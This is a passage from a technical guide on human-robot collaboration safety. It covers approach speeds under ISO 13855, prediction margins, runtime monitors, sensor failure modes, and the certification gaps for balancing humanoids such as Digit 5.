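Other people come into view only when they are already close. If a rack in the earlier SSM example hides people until they are 0.60 m from the arm, the formula permits only 0.20 m/s at that gap. The arm then has to pass the rack at that speed even when nobody is there. Moving the rack usually costs less than slowing the arm.

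Reaching into a machine to save time is foreseeable misuse. A worker who loses 20 seconds to every protective stop may soon learn where she can lean over the light curtain without breaking a beam. ISO 13855 has rules for hazards that people can reach by getting around the safeguard. An assessor should try such routes at the machine, because someone standing on a stack of pallets can reach over a curtain that would otherwise be high enough.

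A startled person may freeze or step the wrong way, and a diver on an umbilical may have no room to step back. After months without trouble, people may also stop watching the machine and rely on it to stop.

### How fast people move

ISO 13855 assumes that people walk at 1.6 m/s and reach at 2.0 m/s. A note in the standard calls these speeds "time tested and proven in practical experience" and adds that other types of approach can be faster or slower.

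*Outdoor Walking Speeds of Apparently Healthy Adults* (Murtagh, Mair and colleagues, 2020) pooled 35 studies with 14,015 participants. *Reference Values for Habitual and Fast Gait Speed in Singapore Adults* (Yang, Leung and colleagues, 2024) timed 379 people over 4 metres and asked them to walk as fast as they could without running. The values in the last three rows of the table are calculated, not measured.

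| Movement | Speed | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Usual walking | 1.31 m/s on average | Murtagh and colleagues |
| Fast walking | 1.72 m/s on average | Murtagh and colleagues |
| Fast walking over 4 m | 1.55 m/s median; middle half 1.40 to 1.70 m/s | Yang and colleagues |
| Jogging | 2.8 m/s | 5 km in 30 minutes |
| Falling forwards | up to 2.7 m/s horizontally at the head | a rigid pole 1.7 m tall, toppling |
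| Quick reach | 1.2 m/s on average, 2.25 m/s at its peak | 60 cm in half a second, with smooth acceleration |

Therefore, 1.6 m/s is closer to an ordinary brisk walk than to an upper limit. About a quarter of the Singapore group walked at 1.70 m/s or more. The error is small if the machine stops quickly. In the SSM example, where the arm takes 0.4 seconds to stop, someone walking at 1.72 m/s covers only 5 cm more than the formula allows for. With the two-legged robot that needed 1.27 seconds to stop, the person covers 15 cm more.

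Running is a bigger problem. A jogger covers 1.12 m in 0.4 seconds, compared with 0.64 m for a person walking, and would hit the arm in the SSM example before the arm stopped, even if the sensors made no error. Near an emergency exit or a loading dock, where running is foreseeable, the designer should calculate with a running speed or add an obstacle that people have to walk around.

The 2.0 m/s figure for hands is also an average over the stopping time, not a maximum. A hand that crosses the light curtain midway through a quick reach is already near its peak speed. *Invariant properties of upper limb movement trajectory control* found that peak speed rises with the distance to the target, so a long reach across a table calls for more caution than a short one.

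### Assuming the worst the body can do

A *reachable set* contains every position a body part could occupy by a given time, if it starts from a known place and stays below a maximum speed. For a hand with a maximum speed of 2.0 m/s, the set is a sphere whose radius grows by 2 cm every hundredth of a second.

*Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei and colleagues, 2026) describes a research controller, SARA shield, that uses these sets. At each control step, the controller plans a short movement followed by a complete stop. It encloses each robot link and each part of the person's body in a capsule, a cylinder with rounded ends, and checks whether any robot capsule could touch a human one before the arm stops. If none could, the arm makes the movement. Otherwise, it continues with the last plan that passed the check. Because every plan ends in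 a stop, an arm that starts from rest always has a checked stop available.

Because the sets follow the person's actual posture, this method wastes less space than a fixed zone. According to *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024), robots using such methods can keep working with a person about 0.2 m away, provided they have continuous measurements of the person's pose. A hand moving at 2.0 m/s covers that distance in 0.1 s, so the arm must be moving slowly enough to stop in less time than that.

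The "worst case" here covers only people whom the sensors have detected and who stay below the assumed speed limit. A person who runs can leave the set of positions predicted for them, and no set is predicted for someone behind a rack unless the designer treats hidden space as occupied.

### Predicting the path

People seldom move at full speed towards a robot, so a controller that predicts where they are going can leave a smaller gap between them and the robot. The controller by Parma and colleagues, described earlier, assumes that the person's acceleration stays constant while the robot brakes. If it cannot find a command that satisfies its limits, it brakes the robot as hard as the motors allow.

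Thumm and colleagues trained a model to predict the positions of 13 joints over the next 0.4 seconds from the previous two seconds of movement. Given true past positions, its predictions for 0.4 seconds ahead were wrong by 6.9 cm on average. In an earlier benchmark with a slightly different set of joints, assuming that the person would not move gave an average error of 8.8 cm. Most people in the recordings evidently moved little in 0.4 seconds, so a low average error is weak evidence that a model can predict a lunge.

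A predictor should widen its margin when it becomes less reliable. This model estimates its uncertainty for each joint, and the margin grows with the estimate. A separate monitor checks for images and movements unlike those in the training data. When it finds one, the system falls back on its previous prediction, which runs out after 0.4 seconds. But in the team's main test, the monitor filtered out only 2 of 436 failed predictions. A movement can look ordinary and still end somewhere unexpected, in which case the monitor may not trigger the fallback.

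Some prototypes react to distance alone. The robot in *Human intention recognition by deep LSTM and transformer networks* starts to slow when the worker's hand is 30 cm from its tool, and its commanded speed reaches zero at 5 cm. Slowing this way may make joint work smoother, but a hand moving at 2.0 m/s crosses those 25 cm in an eighth of a second. Few arms could stop in that time, so the cell would still need a separate safety function.

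### Setting the margin from past errors

*Conformal prediction* sets the margin from a predictor's record of errors. The engineer records movements that were not in the predictor's training data, measures how far each prediction was from the person's true position, and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. For 95% coverage with n recorded errors, the margin is the error at position 0.95 × (n + 1) in the list, rounded up. The method works with any predictor and does not assume the errors follow a bell curve.

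Suppose an engineer wants to know where the trimmer's hand could be in 0.5 seconds. In the worst case, it could be anywhere within 2.0 m/s × 0.5 s = 1.0 m of its present position, a sphere of 4.19 m³. The engineer has 999 recorded errors for predictions 0.5 seconds ahead, and the 950th smallest is 0.20 m. The 95% prediction region is then a sphere of radius 0.20 m around the predicted position. Its volume is 0.034 m³, 125 times smaller than the worst-case sphere. The 0.20 m figure is invented, but plausible given the average error of 6.9 cm at 0.4 seconds.

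With 95% coverage, the trimmer's hand will be outside the predicted region about 5% of the time. If she and the arm come close 200 times a shift, and the system makes one prediction each time, that is about ten misses a shift, or 2,200 in a year of 220 shifts. Most of these misses are harmless because her hand moves away from the arm or the arm is elsewhere. But if in one miss in a thousand her hand enters the arm's path too late for the arm to stop, the arm will hit her about twice a year. With 99.99% coverage, her hand would leave the region only four or five times a year. Calculating that margin requires at least 9,999 recorded errors, and with fewer the formula gives an infinite margin.

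Coverage is also an average over everyone. If one worker with an unusual gait accounts for 2% of encounters, a system can mispredict every one of them and still meet its 95% target by doing slightly better than 95% with everyone else. An assessor should therefore ask for the miss rate for each group of exposed people. The assessor should also ask whether the percentage refers to single predictions or whole encounters, because a system that makes 25 predictions a second has many chances to miss during one encounter.

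### A test against the worst-case rule

Thumm and colleagues compared conformal regions with reachable sets on Human3.6M, a public collection of recorded human movement. They set the coverage at 99.99% for each joint at each moment. To estimate the danger, they replayed the failed predictions at 265 billion random positions around a simulated robot arm and counted the contacts that the safety check would have allowed.

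| Method | Median size of region | Predictions with at least one miss | Upper limit on dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case at 2.0 m/s | 0.69 m³ | 0.29% | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Conformal, separate margin for each joint and moment | 0.09 m³ | 1.3% | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Conformal, one margin factor for the whole prediction | 0.41 m³ | 0.05% | 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Same model, assuming bell-curve errors | 0.01 m³ | 18% | 1.6 × 10⁻² |

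The separate margins made the region 7.6 times smaller than the worst-case region and kept the failure rate just inside the range for PL d. The single factor did better than the worst-case rule on both measures, although its largest regions were about twice as big. The bell-curve assumption failed badly, which is a good reason to distrust any supplier who calculates a margin that way.

These results come from very few people. The team trained the model on five people, calibrated it on half of one person's recordings, and tested it on one other person. They also removed all test movements faster than 2.0 m/s, because the worst-case rule assumes nobody moves faster than that. This made the comparison fair, but it excluded people running or lunging, who matter most here. The system also assumes that one person is always in view, so it does not yet handle someone stepping out from behind a rack.

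The failure rate also depends on how often people are near the robot. In the simulation, the person was in the arm's path for 2.3 minutes an hour. If the risk rises in proportion, a worker who spends 30 minutes an hour there would face up to 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, in the range for PL a. The team acknowledges that even a rate within PL d would not be enough for certification, because their system has a single channel with no backup.

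The system was also tested on a real arm, which in every trial stopped before the operator could reach it, but the number of trials was not reported.

### When people react to the robot

The coverage guarantee holds only if new encounters are statistically like the recorded ones. Installing the margin can break this condition, because people may change how they move once the robot keeps further away or slows earlier. For example, a worker who learns that the arm always gives way may start reaching in sooner, so that the old errors no longer reflect how she moves.

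Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, demonstrated the problem with simulated vehicles that avoided one another. In a test with three vehicles, they set the margins once from 1,000 recorded runs, aiming for a miss rate of at most 10%, but the actual rate was 40.4%. With two vehicles, only one of which used a margin, the same method was far too cautious. The miss rate was 0.3% against a permitted 15%, and some runs ended in deadlock. A change in behaviour can therefore make a margin too small or too large, and the original data do not show which.

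Their remedy is to recalibrate repeatedly. They ran the vehicles with the current margins, recorded 250 new runs, adjusted the margins and started again. After four rounds with three vehicles, the miss rate was 11.0%, or 7.1% if they also retrained the predictor each time. Without retraining, the margins began to drift again in later rounds. Their proof that the margins converge requires each change in them to cause a smaller change in the next round, and nobody has shown that workers behave that way.

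In a factory, the recalibration rounds would involve real people, so the worst-case safeguard would have to stay on. The recordings would then show how people behave around a robot with the safeguard on, and switching it off could change their behaviour again.

Other researchers report similar limits. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems (2026)* warns that updating the margins may invalidate the guarantee, and adds an allowance for the shift this causes. The robot in *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control (2026)* fell slightly short of its 99% safety target, which the paper attributes to errors in the model that estimates the margin during operation.

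### Startle and over-reliance

In *Expectable Motion Unit*, Kirschner, Mayer and colleagues (2021) studied what makes people flinch. They seated 29 people at a tablet and occupied them with a quiz while a robot arm moved nearby. Now and then the arm approached and stopped between 0 and 25 cm from the tablet, at 0.25 m/s in one set of trials and 0.55 to 1.0 m/s in the other. Two observers coded the videos for signs of startle or surprise, such as rapid blinks, body jerks and freezing. The first approach, which nobody expected, produced markedly more signs than later ones.

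The team used the results to set a speed limit that fell as the arm got closer, aiming to startle people in at most 15% of approaches. In a test on 11 other people, the limit roughly met that target at five of the six distances. At the closest, about 4 cm from the fingertips, one observer saw signs of startle in 25% of approaches and the other in 50%, although the arm was moving at only 0.03 m/s. Slowing down is evidently not enough when the arm comes that close. The percentages are a poor guide to how often people would move into danger, because the test was small and had no comparison group, and a blink is much less dangerous than a jump.

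Designers should make the arm's first approach predictable. The arm can signal before it moves and come from the side the worker is facing. The risk assessment should not assume that a startled person will step back.

People startle less as they get used to the machine, but they may also become less cautious. The experiment cannot show how people behave after months of trouble-free use, because each person had only one session with the robot. OSHA's warning about over-familiarity and the death after two uneventful cycles of the test run both suggest that caution fades, but neither shows how fast. A site could measure this by recording how close workers' hands come to the moving arm in the first month and again in the sixth. If that distance shrinks, retraining may help for a while, but the designer should not rely on workers' vigilance for protection.

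### Worst case or prediction?

The argument for worst-case design is that an assessor can check it with a stopwatch and a tape measure. It does not depend on recordings of particular people's movements, and it still holds if people change their habits, as long as they stay below the assumed speed.

Its critics reply that a machine which keeps stopping will not stay safe for long, because people will find a way round the safeguard. The claim about frequent stops has good support from the simulations by Parma and colleagues and the two production cells that Bajrami and colleagues observed. In those cells, workers stayed mostly in a compact area in front of the fixture and rarely entered large parts of the safety zone. But neither team counted bypasses, so there is no figure to weigh against the added risk of a smaller margin. It is still reasonable to expect frustrated workers to bypass a scanner,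 and designers should treat this as foreseeable misuse.

For now, prediction is therefore best used to steer the arm clear of the worker while a separate safety function enforces the worst-case distance. Simpler changes, such as moving a walkway out of the scanner's range, can also prevent some unnecessary stops. Supervisors should review the log of protective stops every month and ask workers which ones annoy them, because somebody will eventually try to bypass those.

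### Children and people with impaired movement or sight

The age limit of 14 in ISO 13855 matters because children can move faster than adults. In *Kinematic characteristics of second‐order motor planning and performance*, children aged 6 and 10 reached for objects with higher peak wrist and finger speeds than adults. Children may also reach before a machine has finished, as the boy at the Moscow chess tournament did. Where children are present, a designer should prefer a barrier or a machine too weak to hurt them over a separation distance based on adult movement.

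Many older people walk far more slowly than the standard assumes. *Percentile model and usual gait speed reference values in Colombian older adults* reports an average of 0.79 m/s among 11,945 people. In *Asian Reference Values for Handgrip Strength, Gait Speed, Five‐Times‐Sit‐to‐Stand Test, Muscle Mass*, the slowest 5% of women aged 85 to 94 walked at 0.18 m/s or less. At 0.18 m/s, crossing a zone 2 m wide takes 11 seconds, compared with 1.5 seconds at the usual adult pace.

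The separation formula is cautious for people who approach slowly, because the machine has more time to stop. They are at risk when a protection relies on them getting out of the way. If they cannot, the stopping function may need a higher performance level.

Prediction may also work less well for them. According to *Motor Function Assessment of Upper Limb in Stroke Patients*, people who have had a stroke make slower and more variable pointing movements than healthy people. Yang and colleagues excluded anyone who needed a walking aid, and designers of training data may do the same. A camera system trained on people standing upright might misread a wheelchair user or someone bent over a walking frame. The developer should test the system with these people and report its miss rate for them separately.

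People with impaired sight may not notice a warning light or see the arm coming, so an audible signal is more useful to them. The machine must stop whether or not they react. A white cane can enter the danger zone before its owner does, so the sensor should detect the cane, or the separation distance should allow for its length.

Limiting the force a robot can exert protects people however they move. In *Acceptance of Industrial Collaborative Robots by People With Disabilities in Sheltered Workshops*, researchers limited an arm's joint torque to 25 newton-metres and placed the arm so that its reach was 0.8 m when it was closest to the participant. They calculated a collision force of 31 N and a pressure of 7.8 N/cm², well below the limits for the face. That calculation leaves out the momentum of the moving arm, so the real peak could be higher. An integrator who copies the arrangement should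 measure the impact and ask a doctor whether limits based on healthy adults suit the people who will use the robot.

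## Building the runtime monitor and choosing what it does when it acts

While the machine is working, the runtime monitor enforces the distances, speeds and force limits worked out so far, which protect people only if they are enforced. The monitor's designer has to choose sensors, make sure every reaction finishes in the time available, and decide what the machine should do when the monitor takes over.

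### A simple channel that overrides a complex one

The software that plans a robot's movements can be very large, include trained neural networks, and change with every update, so verifying all of it to PL d is rarely practical. In the *Simplex pattern*, engineers verify a small part instead. A complex controller proposes each movement, and a short decision program checks it against a safety condition. If the movement would break the condition, the program switches control to a simple fallback controller, which may do nothing but brake.

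Suppose a person is 1.30 m from the arm in the SSM example, and the planner commands a speed of 1.3 m/s. The separation formula allows at most 1.10 m/s at that distance, so the monitor caps the speed or stops the arm. It does this whether the planner has a bug, a bad update or a poorly trained network.

The planner then needs no performance level, because the safety function consists only of the sensor, the decision program, the fallback controller and the brakes. This works only if the planner cannot block, delay or reconfigure the monitor. The monitor must also act while the fallback can still succeed. At 1.0 m/s the arm needs a gap of 1.21 m, so a monitor that waits until the gap is 1.00 m acts too late. The research controller SARA shield avoids acting too late by approving a movement only if a safe stop can follow it. A control barrier function can serve the same purpose.

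The chipmaker NVIDIA sells a similarly divided platform called Halos for Robotics. Trained networks run on the main processors of a computer module, while the decision program runs on a separate safety processor with its own power, clocks and connections. That program is a *finite-state machine*, a fixed list of states with rules for moving between them, so an engineer can check every rule. NVIDIA describes the safety processor as capable of SIL 3, which corresponds to PL e. The rating does not cover whether the networks on the main processors recognise a person.

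### From sensor reading to standstill

In the SSM example, the arm moves at 1.0 m/s, reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes in 0.3 seconds. The table divides the reaction and braking time among the stages of a typical chain, starting when a person walking at 1.6 m/s enters a laser scanner's protective field. The individual times are illustrative.

| Stage | Time | Running total | Person has walked | Arm has moved |
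|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner detects the person in two sweeps | 60 ms | 60 ms | 0.10 m | 0.06 m |
| Network carries the signal | 10 ms | 70 ms | 0.11 m | 0.07 m |
| Safety controller completes its cycle and orders a stop | 20 ms | 90 ms | 0.14 m | 0.09 m |
| Motor drives receive the order | 10 ms | 100 ms | 0.16 m | 0.10 m |
| Arm brakes to a standstill | 300 ms | 400 ms | 0.64 m | 0.25 m |

The scanner waits for a second sweep so that a speck of dust does not stop the arm. The controller works in fixed cycles, and a signal that arrives just after a cycle begins waits for the next one. The time budget therefore has to use the longest time for each stage, not the average.

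Replacing the scanner with a camera changes the first row. At 30 frames per second, the system may wait 33 ms for the next frame. If the network takes 40 ms to process it and the monitor requires two more frames for confirmation, detection takes 140 ms instead of 60 ms. The protective separation distance grows from 1.21 m to 1.42 m, before any allowance for the camera's larger position errors.

The budget also has to cover the case when no signal arrives. A *watchdog* is a timer that triggers the safe state if no valid message arrives in time. Without one, a broken link looks the same as a link with nothing to report.

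Ding and colleagues tested this on a Unitree G1, the two-legged robot whose stopping times appeared earlier. They cut its radio link in four ways: switching off the access point, disconnecting an antenna, unplugging a cable and stopping the safety controller. In three trials of each, the robot came to a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds and never fell.

The watchdog limit, the robot's reception delay and its longest stopping time add up to about 1.21 seconds, so the slowest trial slightly exceeded the budget. A separation calculation should use the longer figure. Twelve trials are also too few to show that falls are rare, because a robot that falls in one trial out of five on average would still have a 7% chance of completing all twelve without a fall.

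### Laser scanners and learned cameras

A safety laser scanner sweeps an infrared beam across a flat plane and measures the distance to whatever reflects it. A learned camera system covers a larger volume and can distinguish a person from a pallet, but its training limits how well it does so.

| | Certified laser scanner | Learned camera system |
|---|---|---|
| Detects | Objects above a stated size that cross its plane | People who resemble those in its training data |
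| Performance level | Usually PL d | None unless the developer can justify one for the whole function |
| Misses | Body parts above or below the plane; people behind obstacles | Unusual postures, clothing or lighting; people behind obstacles |
| Stops needlessly for | Pallets, dust, anything else in the field | Objects that look like people |

The developer has to find a trained network's limits by testing, because nobody can draw them on a plan of the cell the way an engineer can draw the scanner's blind spots.

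Some people reject learned perception for this job altogether, as in EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (2026). The argument for using it is that a scanner cannot protect someone whose body never crosses its scanning plane, and that stopping for every pallet makes some jobs impossible. A reasonable compromise is to let the cameras add stops that the scanner would miss, but not cancel the scanner's stops. If the network fails, the machine loses some extra protection but keeps its certified safety function.

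If the cameras alone perform the safety function, the developer needs to know the miss rate, which is how often the system fails to detect a person. NVIDIA reports more than 22,000 safety mechanisms for finding faults in its chip, but gives no miss rate for a system built on it.

### Why three frames are not three independent chances

Suppose a camera system misses a person in 1% of frames, and the monitor stops the machine if it detects someone in any of three consecutive frames. Multiplying the three miss rates gives a one-in-a-million chance of missing the person in all three frames. This calculation is valid only if a miss in one frame doesn't make a miss in the next more likely.

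Very little changes in the 33 ms between frames. If a box hides a picker in one frame, it will probably hide her in the next two. If the network does not recognise someone in a rain poncho, it will probably still not recognise them a tenth of a second later.

In a simple model of the effect, something about the person or the scene makes the system miss 90% of frames in 1% of encounters, while it misses only 0.1% of frames in all other encounters. The average miss rate is still about 1% per frame.

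| Frames in a row | Chance of missing all, if independent | Chance of missing all, with the hard encounters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 137 |
| 10 | 1 in 10²⁰ | 1 in 287 |

The true miss rate over three frames is about 7,300 times the rate that simple multiplication gives, and waiting for more frames barely lowers it. The proportions are invented, but the miss rate is still high under a milder assumption. Ding and colleagues conservatively assume that 10% of failures in redundant safety hardware disable both channels together, a share called the *common-cause factor*. If 10% of the camera's misses lasted through all three frames, the miss rate would be about one in a thousand.

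A second sensor helps only if it fails in different situations from the first. A laser scanner will detect the person in the poncho, but a box can block both the scanner and a camera mounted beside it. A camera across the aisle can see around the box, but if it runs the same network as the first camera, it will probably misread the poncho too. The developer should therefore stage whole encounters with people who crouch, carry boxes and wear odd clothing, and count those in which no sensor detected the person in time.

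False alarms also add up. At 30 frames per second, a camera system processes 108,000 frames an hour, so one false alarm per 100,000 frames means about nine needless stops in an eight-hour shift. Requiring a detection in three consecutive frames removes brief glitches, but a single missed frame then delays a real stop. It also doesn't filter out persistent errors, such as a jacket on a hook that the system keeps detecting as a person.

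Halos includes another monitor that checks the camera images. If a light fails or steam covers a lens, it signals that the detections are no longer reliable, and the system falls back on the robot's own safety sensors. This monitor deals with visibly degraded images, but the detector might also miss a person in strange clothing when the image is clear.

Such monitors can perform poorly in tests. The one by Thumm and colleagues, described earlier, missed more than 99% of failed predictions. An assessor should ask for the false-alarm rate as well as the miss rate, since a monitor could catch every failure by rejecting every image. NVIDIA gives neither rate for its own monitor.

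### What a machine-checked proof covers

Developers can test a camera to estimate how often it misses people. They can prove that the decision program always behaves as specified, because it is small and follows fixed rules.

*LeanSafeHRC* (Rashid, 2026) describes a monitor that supervises a robot working with people. The monitor is written in Lean 4, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. The proofs apply to the code that runs, so nobody has to show separately that the program matches a verified design.

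The monitor compares current readings with four fixed thresholds: warning distance, stopping distance, maximum speed and maximum contact force. It then rates the risk as safe, warning, danger or emergency. Distance sets the initial rating, and excessive speed, excessive force or an emergency signal can only raise it. The corresponding actions are to continue, slow down, make a protective stop and make an emergency stop.

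Lean checked three main results, which hold for every combination of thresholds and readings:

- The monitor chooses only actions that its policy permits at the rated risk.
- The robot continues without restriction only if the rating is "safe".
- Among the permitted actions, the monitor always chooses the mildest.

Rashid then ran the monitor on seven example states.

| State | Rating | Action |
|---|---|---|
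| No person present | Safe | Continue |
| Person at a safe distance | Safe | Continue |
| Person within the warning distance | Warning | Slow down |
| Person at a safe distance, robot too fast | Warning | Slow down |
| Person within the stopping distance | Danger | Protective stop |
| Person at a safe distance, contact force too high | Danger | Protective stop |
| Person at a safe distance, emergency signal on | Emergency | Emergency stop |

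These cover every rating and action. None combines two violations, such as a robot that is both too close to a person and too fast, but the general proofs cover those combinations.

The proofs assume that the sensor readings are correct. If a camera wrongly reports that nobody is present, the monitor lets the robot continue, and all three results still hold. Readings can also conflict, as in the sixth state. A person at a safe distance cannot be pressing on the robot, so either one of the readings is wrong or the force comes from something else. The monitor stops the robot, which is sensible, but it has no rule for determining which sensor, if either, is wrong.

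It also takes the thresholds as given. The results would hold even for a stopping distance of zero, so the integrator still has to calculate the distance from the robot's speed and braking.

The monitor's readings carry no time stamp, so it treats a half-second-old position as current, although a walking person may have moved 0.8 m since. Rashid has not yet connected the monitor to live sensors or a physical robot, and there is no proof of how quickly it responds. The monitor also assesses each set of readings independently of the last, so a controller that simply followed its output would restart the robot as soon as the readings looked safe again.

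For a program with four ratings and four actions, the proofs establish little that careful testing could not. The approach will be more valuable for monitors with too many combinations to test. In a safety case, it can support the claim that the decision rules are correct, but the sensors, thresholds, timing and brakes need separate evidence.

### When cutting the power is the wrong response

LeanSafeHRC's policy permits an emergency stop at every level of risk. This is reasonable if a hard stop is never more dangerous than a gentle one, which depends on the machine. EN 60204-1 defines three categories of stop by what happens to the machine's power.

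| Stop category | What happens | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power goes off at once | A balancing robot falls |
| 1 | The machine stops under power, then power goes off | It falls if its final posture is unstable |
| 2 | The machine stops and power stays on | It may move or fall if the controls fail |

An arm bolted to the floor usually has brakes that clamp when the power fails, so a Category 0 stop leaves it motionless. Such a machine is *fail-passive* because it needs neither power nor working software to stay safe. A two-legged humanoid needs both to make the constant small corrections that keep it upright. Ding and colleagues call the mismatch between such robots and standards that rely on cutting power the "fail-passive gap".

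This is serious because the robot is heavy. *Agility Launches Digit 5* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that Digit 5, a humanoid from Agility Robotics, weighs 284 pounds (129 kg) and stands nearly six feet tall. If its centre of mass is 0.9 m above the floor, a fall to the ground releases about 1,100 joules. By comparison, the arm in the earlier contact example had about 2 joules when moving at its speed limit for contact with a person's chest.

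In their August 2026 feasibility study, Ding and colleagues at Siemens tried to find where the safety chain for a humanoid breaks down. They placed the G1 in a cell measuring 3 by 1.5 metres, where it picked up and moved a small cube. A light curtain guarded the open side, and a certified safety controller sent the stop command by radio.

The paper's baseline for the comparison below is a conventional Siemens emergency-stop circuit, in which two contactors (heavy-duty electrical switches) cut the power.

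| Part of the chain | Conventional circuit, dangerous failures per hour | Humanoid cell |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the danger | 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ | Can be calculated from component data |
| Deciding to stop | 5.0 × 10⁻⁹ | Can be calculated from component data |
| Stopping the machine | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ | Unknown |
| **Total** | **7.4 × 10⁻⁹ (PL e)** | **Unknown** |

In the humanoid, the robot's balancing software takes the place of the contactors. It runs on an ordinary computer with no safety rating, and nobody has established how often it fails dangerously. Without that figure, the dangerous failure rate of the whole safety chain can't be calculated, even with a better light curtain.

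Stopping a walking robot is also physically harder than stopping an arm. The robot can slow down quickly when both feet are on the ground, but if one foot is in the air, it usually has to complete the step first and may topple if it brakes too sharply. The separation distance has to allow for the slowest case, in which the stop command arrives mid-step.

Ding and colleagues tentatively compare the G1's response to a Category 1 stop. But the robot stays powered to keep standing, which fits Category 2 at least as well. They leave the classification open until someone verifies how the robot stops and whether its power ever goes off.

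Researchers have also studied a learned monitor that predicts whether a humanoid can still reach a balanced stop and intervenes while it still can. This addresses the Simplex requirement to act in time. However, the monitor outputs a statistical confidence, not the failure rate that certification needs.

Agility Robotics ran into the same problem. Its *Built for the Real World* explains that the robot once relied on an external safety controller and would fall if communication failed. The company later put a safety controller on board and added a Category 1 stop, which also takes effect when the link is lost. That stop ends with the power off, so an assessor should ask what posture the robot is in by then.

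Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that Digit 5 can stop or sit to avoid hitting someone. If a seated robot is stable without power, it is fail-passive again, and a technician can switch it off before working on it. But the robot needs time to sit, and a person may arrive while it is still moving. The separation distance would have to cover the whole movement, plus the space the robot could fall into if the movement failed.

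Stopping is not always safe for other machines either. An arm that stops while pressing a hand against a table keeps the hand trapped, so people need a way to push the arm back. Moving after a collision can be worse, as when a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian while pulling over in San Francisco in 2023. For each hazard, the designer should work out what the chosen safe state would do to someone already touching the machine or under it.

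### The unfinished standard and the Digit 5 announcement

ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill the gap in the standards for balancing robots. It covers industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright, whether they have legs or wheels, but not robots in homes or places open to the public. In June 2026 ISO listed it as a committee draft under consultation, an early stage at which requirements can still change. Part 2, on integrating these robots into a workplace, is to follow.

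Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the working group, reports in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that drafting began in July 2025 on a three-year schedule. That points to completion in mid-2028. DIN, the German standards body, lists a project begun in March 2026 to adopt the text as a European standard. Adoption would not by itself make it a harmonised standard under the Machinery Regulation.

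Agility announced Digit 5 on 15 September 2026 in a press release, *Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work* (2026). The company uses "cooperative safety" to mean that the robot can share a space with people, at a safe distance and without barriers. This claim concerns only separation and is not evidence that contact with the robot would be safe.

*Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that Agility's Digit 5 uses AI to detect people and trigger stops or evasive movements, gives visible and audible signals, and has an independent safety controller. The article also describes a partnership with FORT Robotics that Agility added in October. It includes a hand-held device that lets a supervisor stop a robot, and systems that extend detection beyond the robot's own sensors. Like any emergency stop, the hand-held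 device is only a backup.

These accounts describe a design. When NVIDIA described its work with Agility, its laboratory was still inspecting the robot's safety software, AI components and cybersecurity, and final certification by an independent body was to follow. The laboratory is an accredited inspection body, but it checks how customers have integrated NVIDIA's own products, so the independent certificate matters more. The Claims Journal report on Digit 5's launch mentions no certificate.

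Approvals for earlier Digit models do not carry over to Digit 5. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that an earlier Digit received a safety controller with functions at PL d. Agility Robotics says in *Beyond the Hype* that a US-recognised test laboratory approved Digit on one customer's production line. Neither the controller nor the approval shows that Digit 5 can detect a person and stop in time on an open floor.

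The 65,000 hours that Digit robots have worked for customers are weak evidence for the same reason. Agility says that every humanoid it deployed before Digit 5 worked behind physical barriers. Even 65,000 injury-free hours on open floors would rule out, with 95% confidence, only injury rates above about one per 22,000 hours.

The schedule has already moved. Before the launch, eWeek's *Digit v5 Humanoid Robot Targets 20-Hour Workdays With Rapid Charging* reported that the first customers would receive units in December 2026. At the launch, Koetsier gave mid-2027 for early access and late 2027 for wider availability. Both dates fall before the standard is likely to be complete.

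According to Le Fil Robotique's *Le Digit 5 d'Agility gagne de nouvelles jambes, batteries et améliorations* (2026), Agility also plans to sell the robot in the European Union and is seeking the CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU law. Because trained software detects people and triggers stops, the company may need a notified body's approval first. A buyer should ask for the certificate, check which version of the robot and software it covers, and read its conditions on floors, loads and people.

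### How monitors fail in use

A monitor can lose its independence through a shared part that nobody listed. Suppose the planner and the monitor take the arm's speed from the same joint sensor. If the sensor reports 0.2 m/s while the arm moves at 1.0 m/s, the monitor will not detect the error. Ding and colleagues avoided relying on the robot's own perception by putting the light curtain outside the robot. They also left the robot's built-in obstacle detection out of the safety argument, because they had not established its reliability or independence.

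Clock faults are easy to overlook. Halos discards detections whose time stamps are too old, which works only if the clocks are right. If the camera and the monitor share a clock and it freezes, every image appears current. If they have separate clocks that drift apart, the monitor may accept old images or reject new ones. The integrator should freeze the camera's last image, shift or stop each clock, and disconnect each cable, one at a time, and confirm after each test that the machine reaches its safe state within the time budget.

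Staff frustrated by needless stops may bypass a monitor, even one that works exactly as specified. NVIDIA gives the example of driverless forklifts that crawl or stop while loading trailers because their sensors wrongly register cargo and trailer walls as obstacles.

NVIDIA's alternative is to *mute* the forklift's sensors, or temporarily suspend their effect under set conditions. The system mutes them while the forklift is inside the trailer and building cameras detect nobody in the loading area, then reactivates them when a worker enters. The certification company TÜV Rheinland has inspected this safety concept, but that is different from certifying an installed system.

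Muting the forklift's own sensors makes a missed detection much more dangerous, because they are the only backup if the building's cameras miss a worker. The cameras and the muting logic therefore need the full performance level of the function they replace. An assessor should also check what happens if someone entered the trailer before the forklift and is now out of the cameras' view.

Ding and colleagues have not yet measured needless stops in their humanoid cell, though they plan to. A buyer should ask for the rate of needless stops as well as the miss rate, and have the supplier demonstrate both with the site's own loads, lighting and work clothes. Any bypass switch should need a key, show a warning and turn off automatically.

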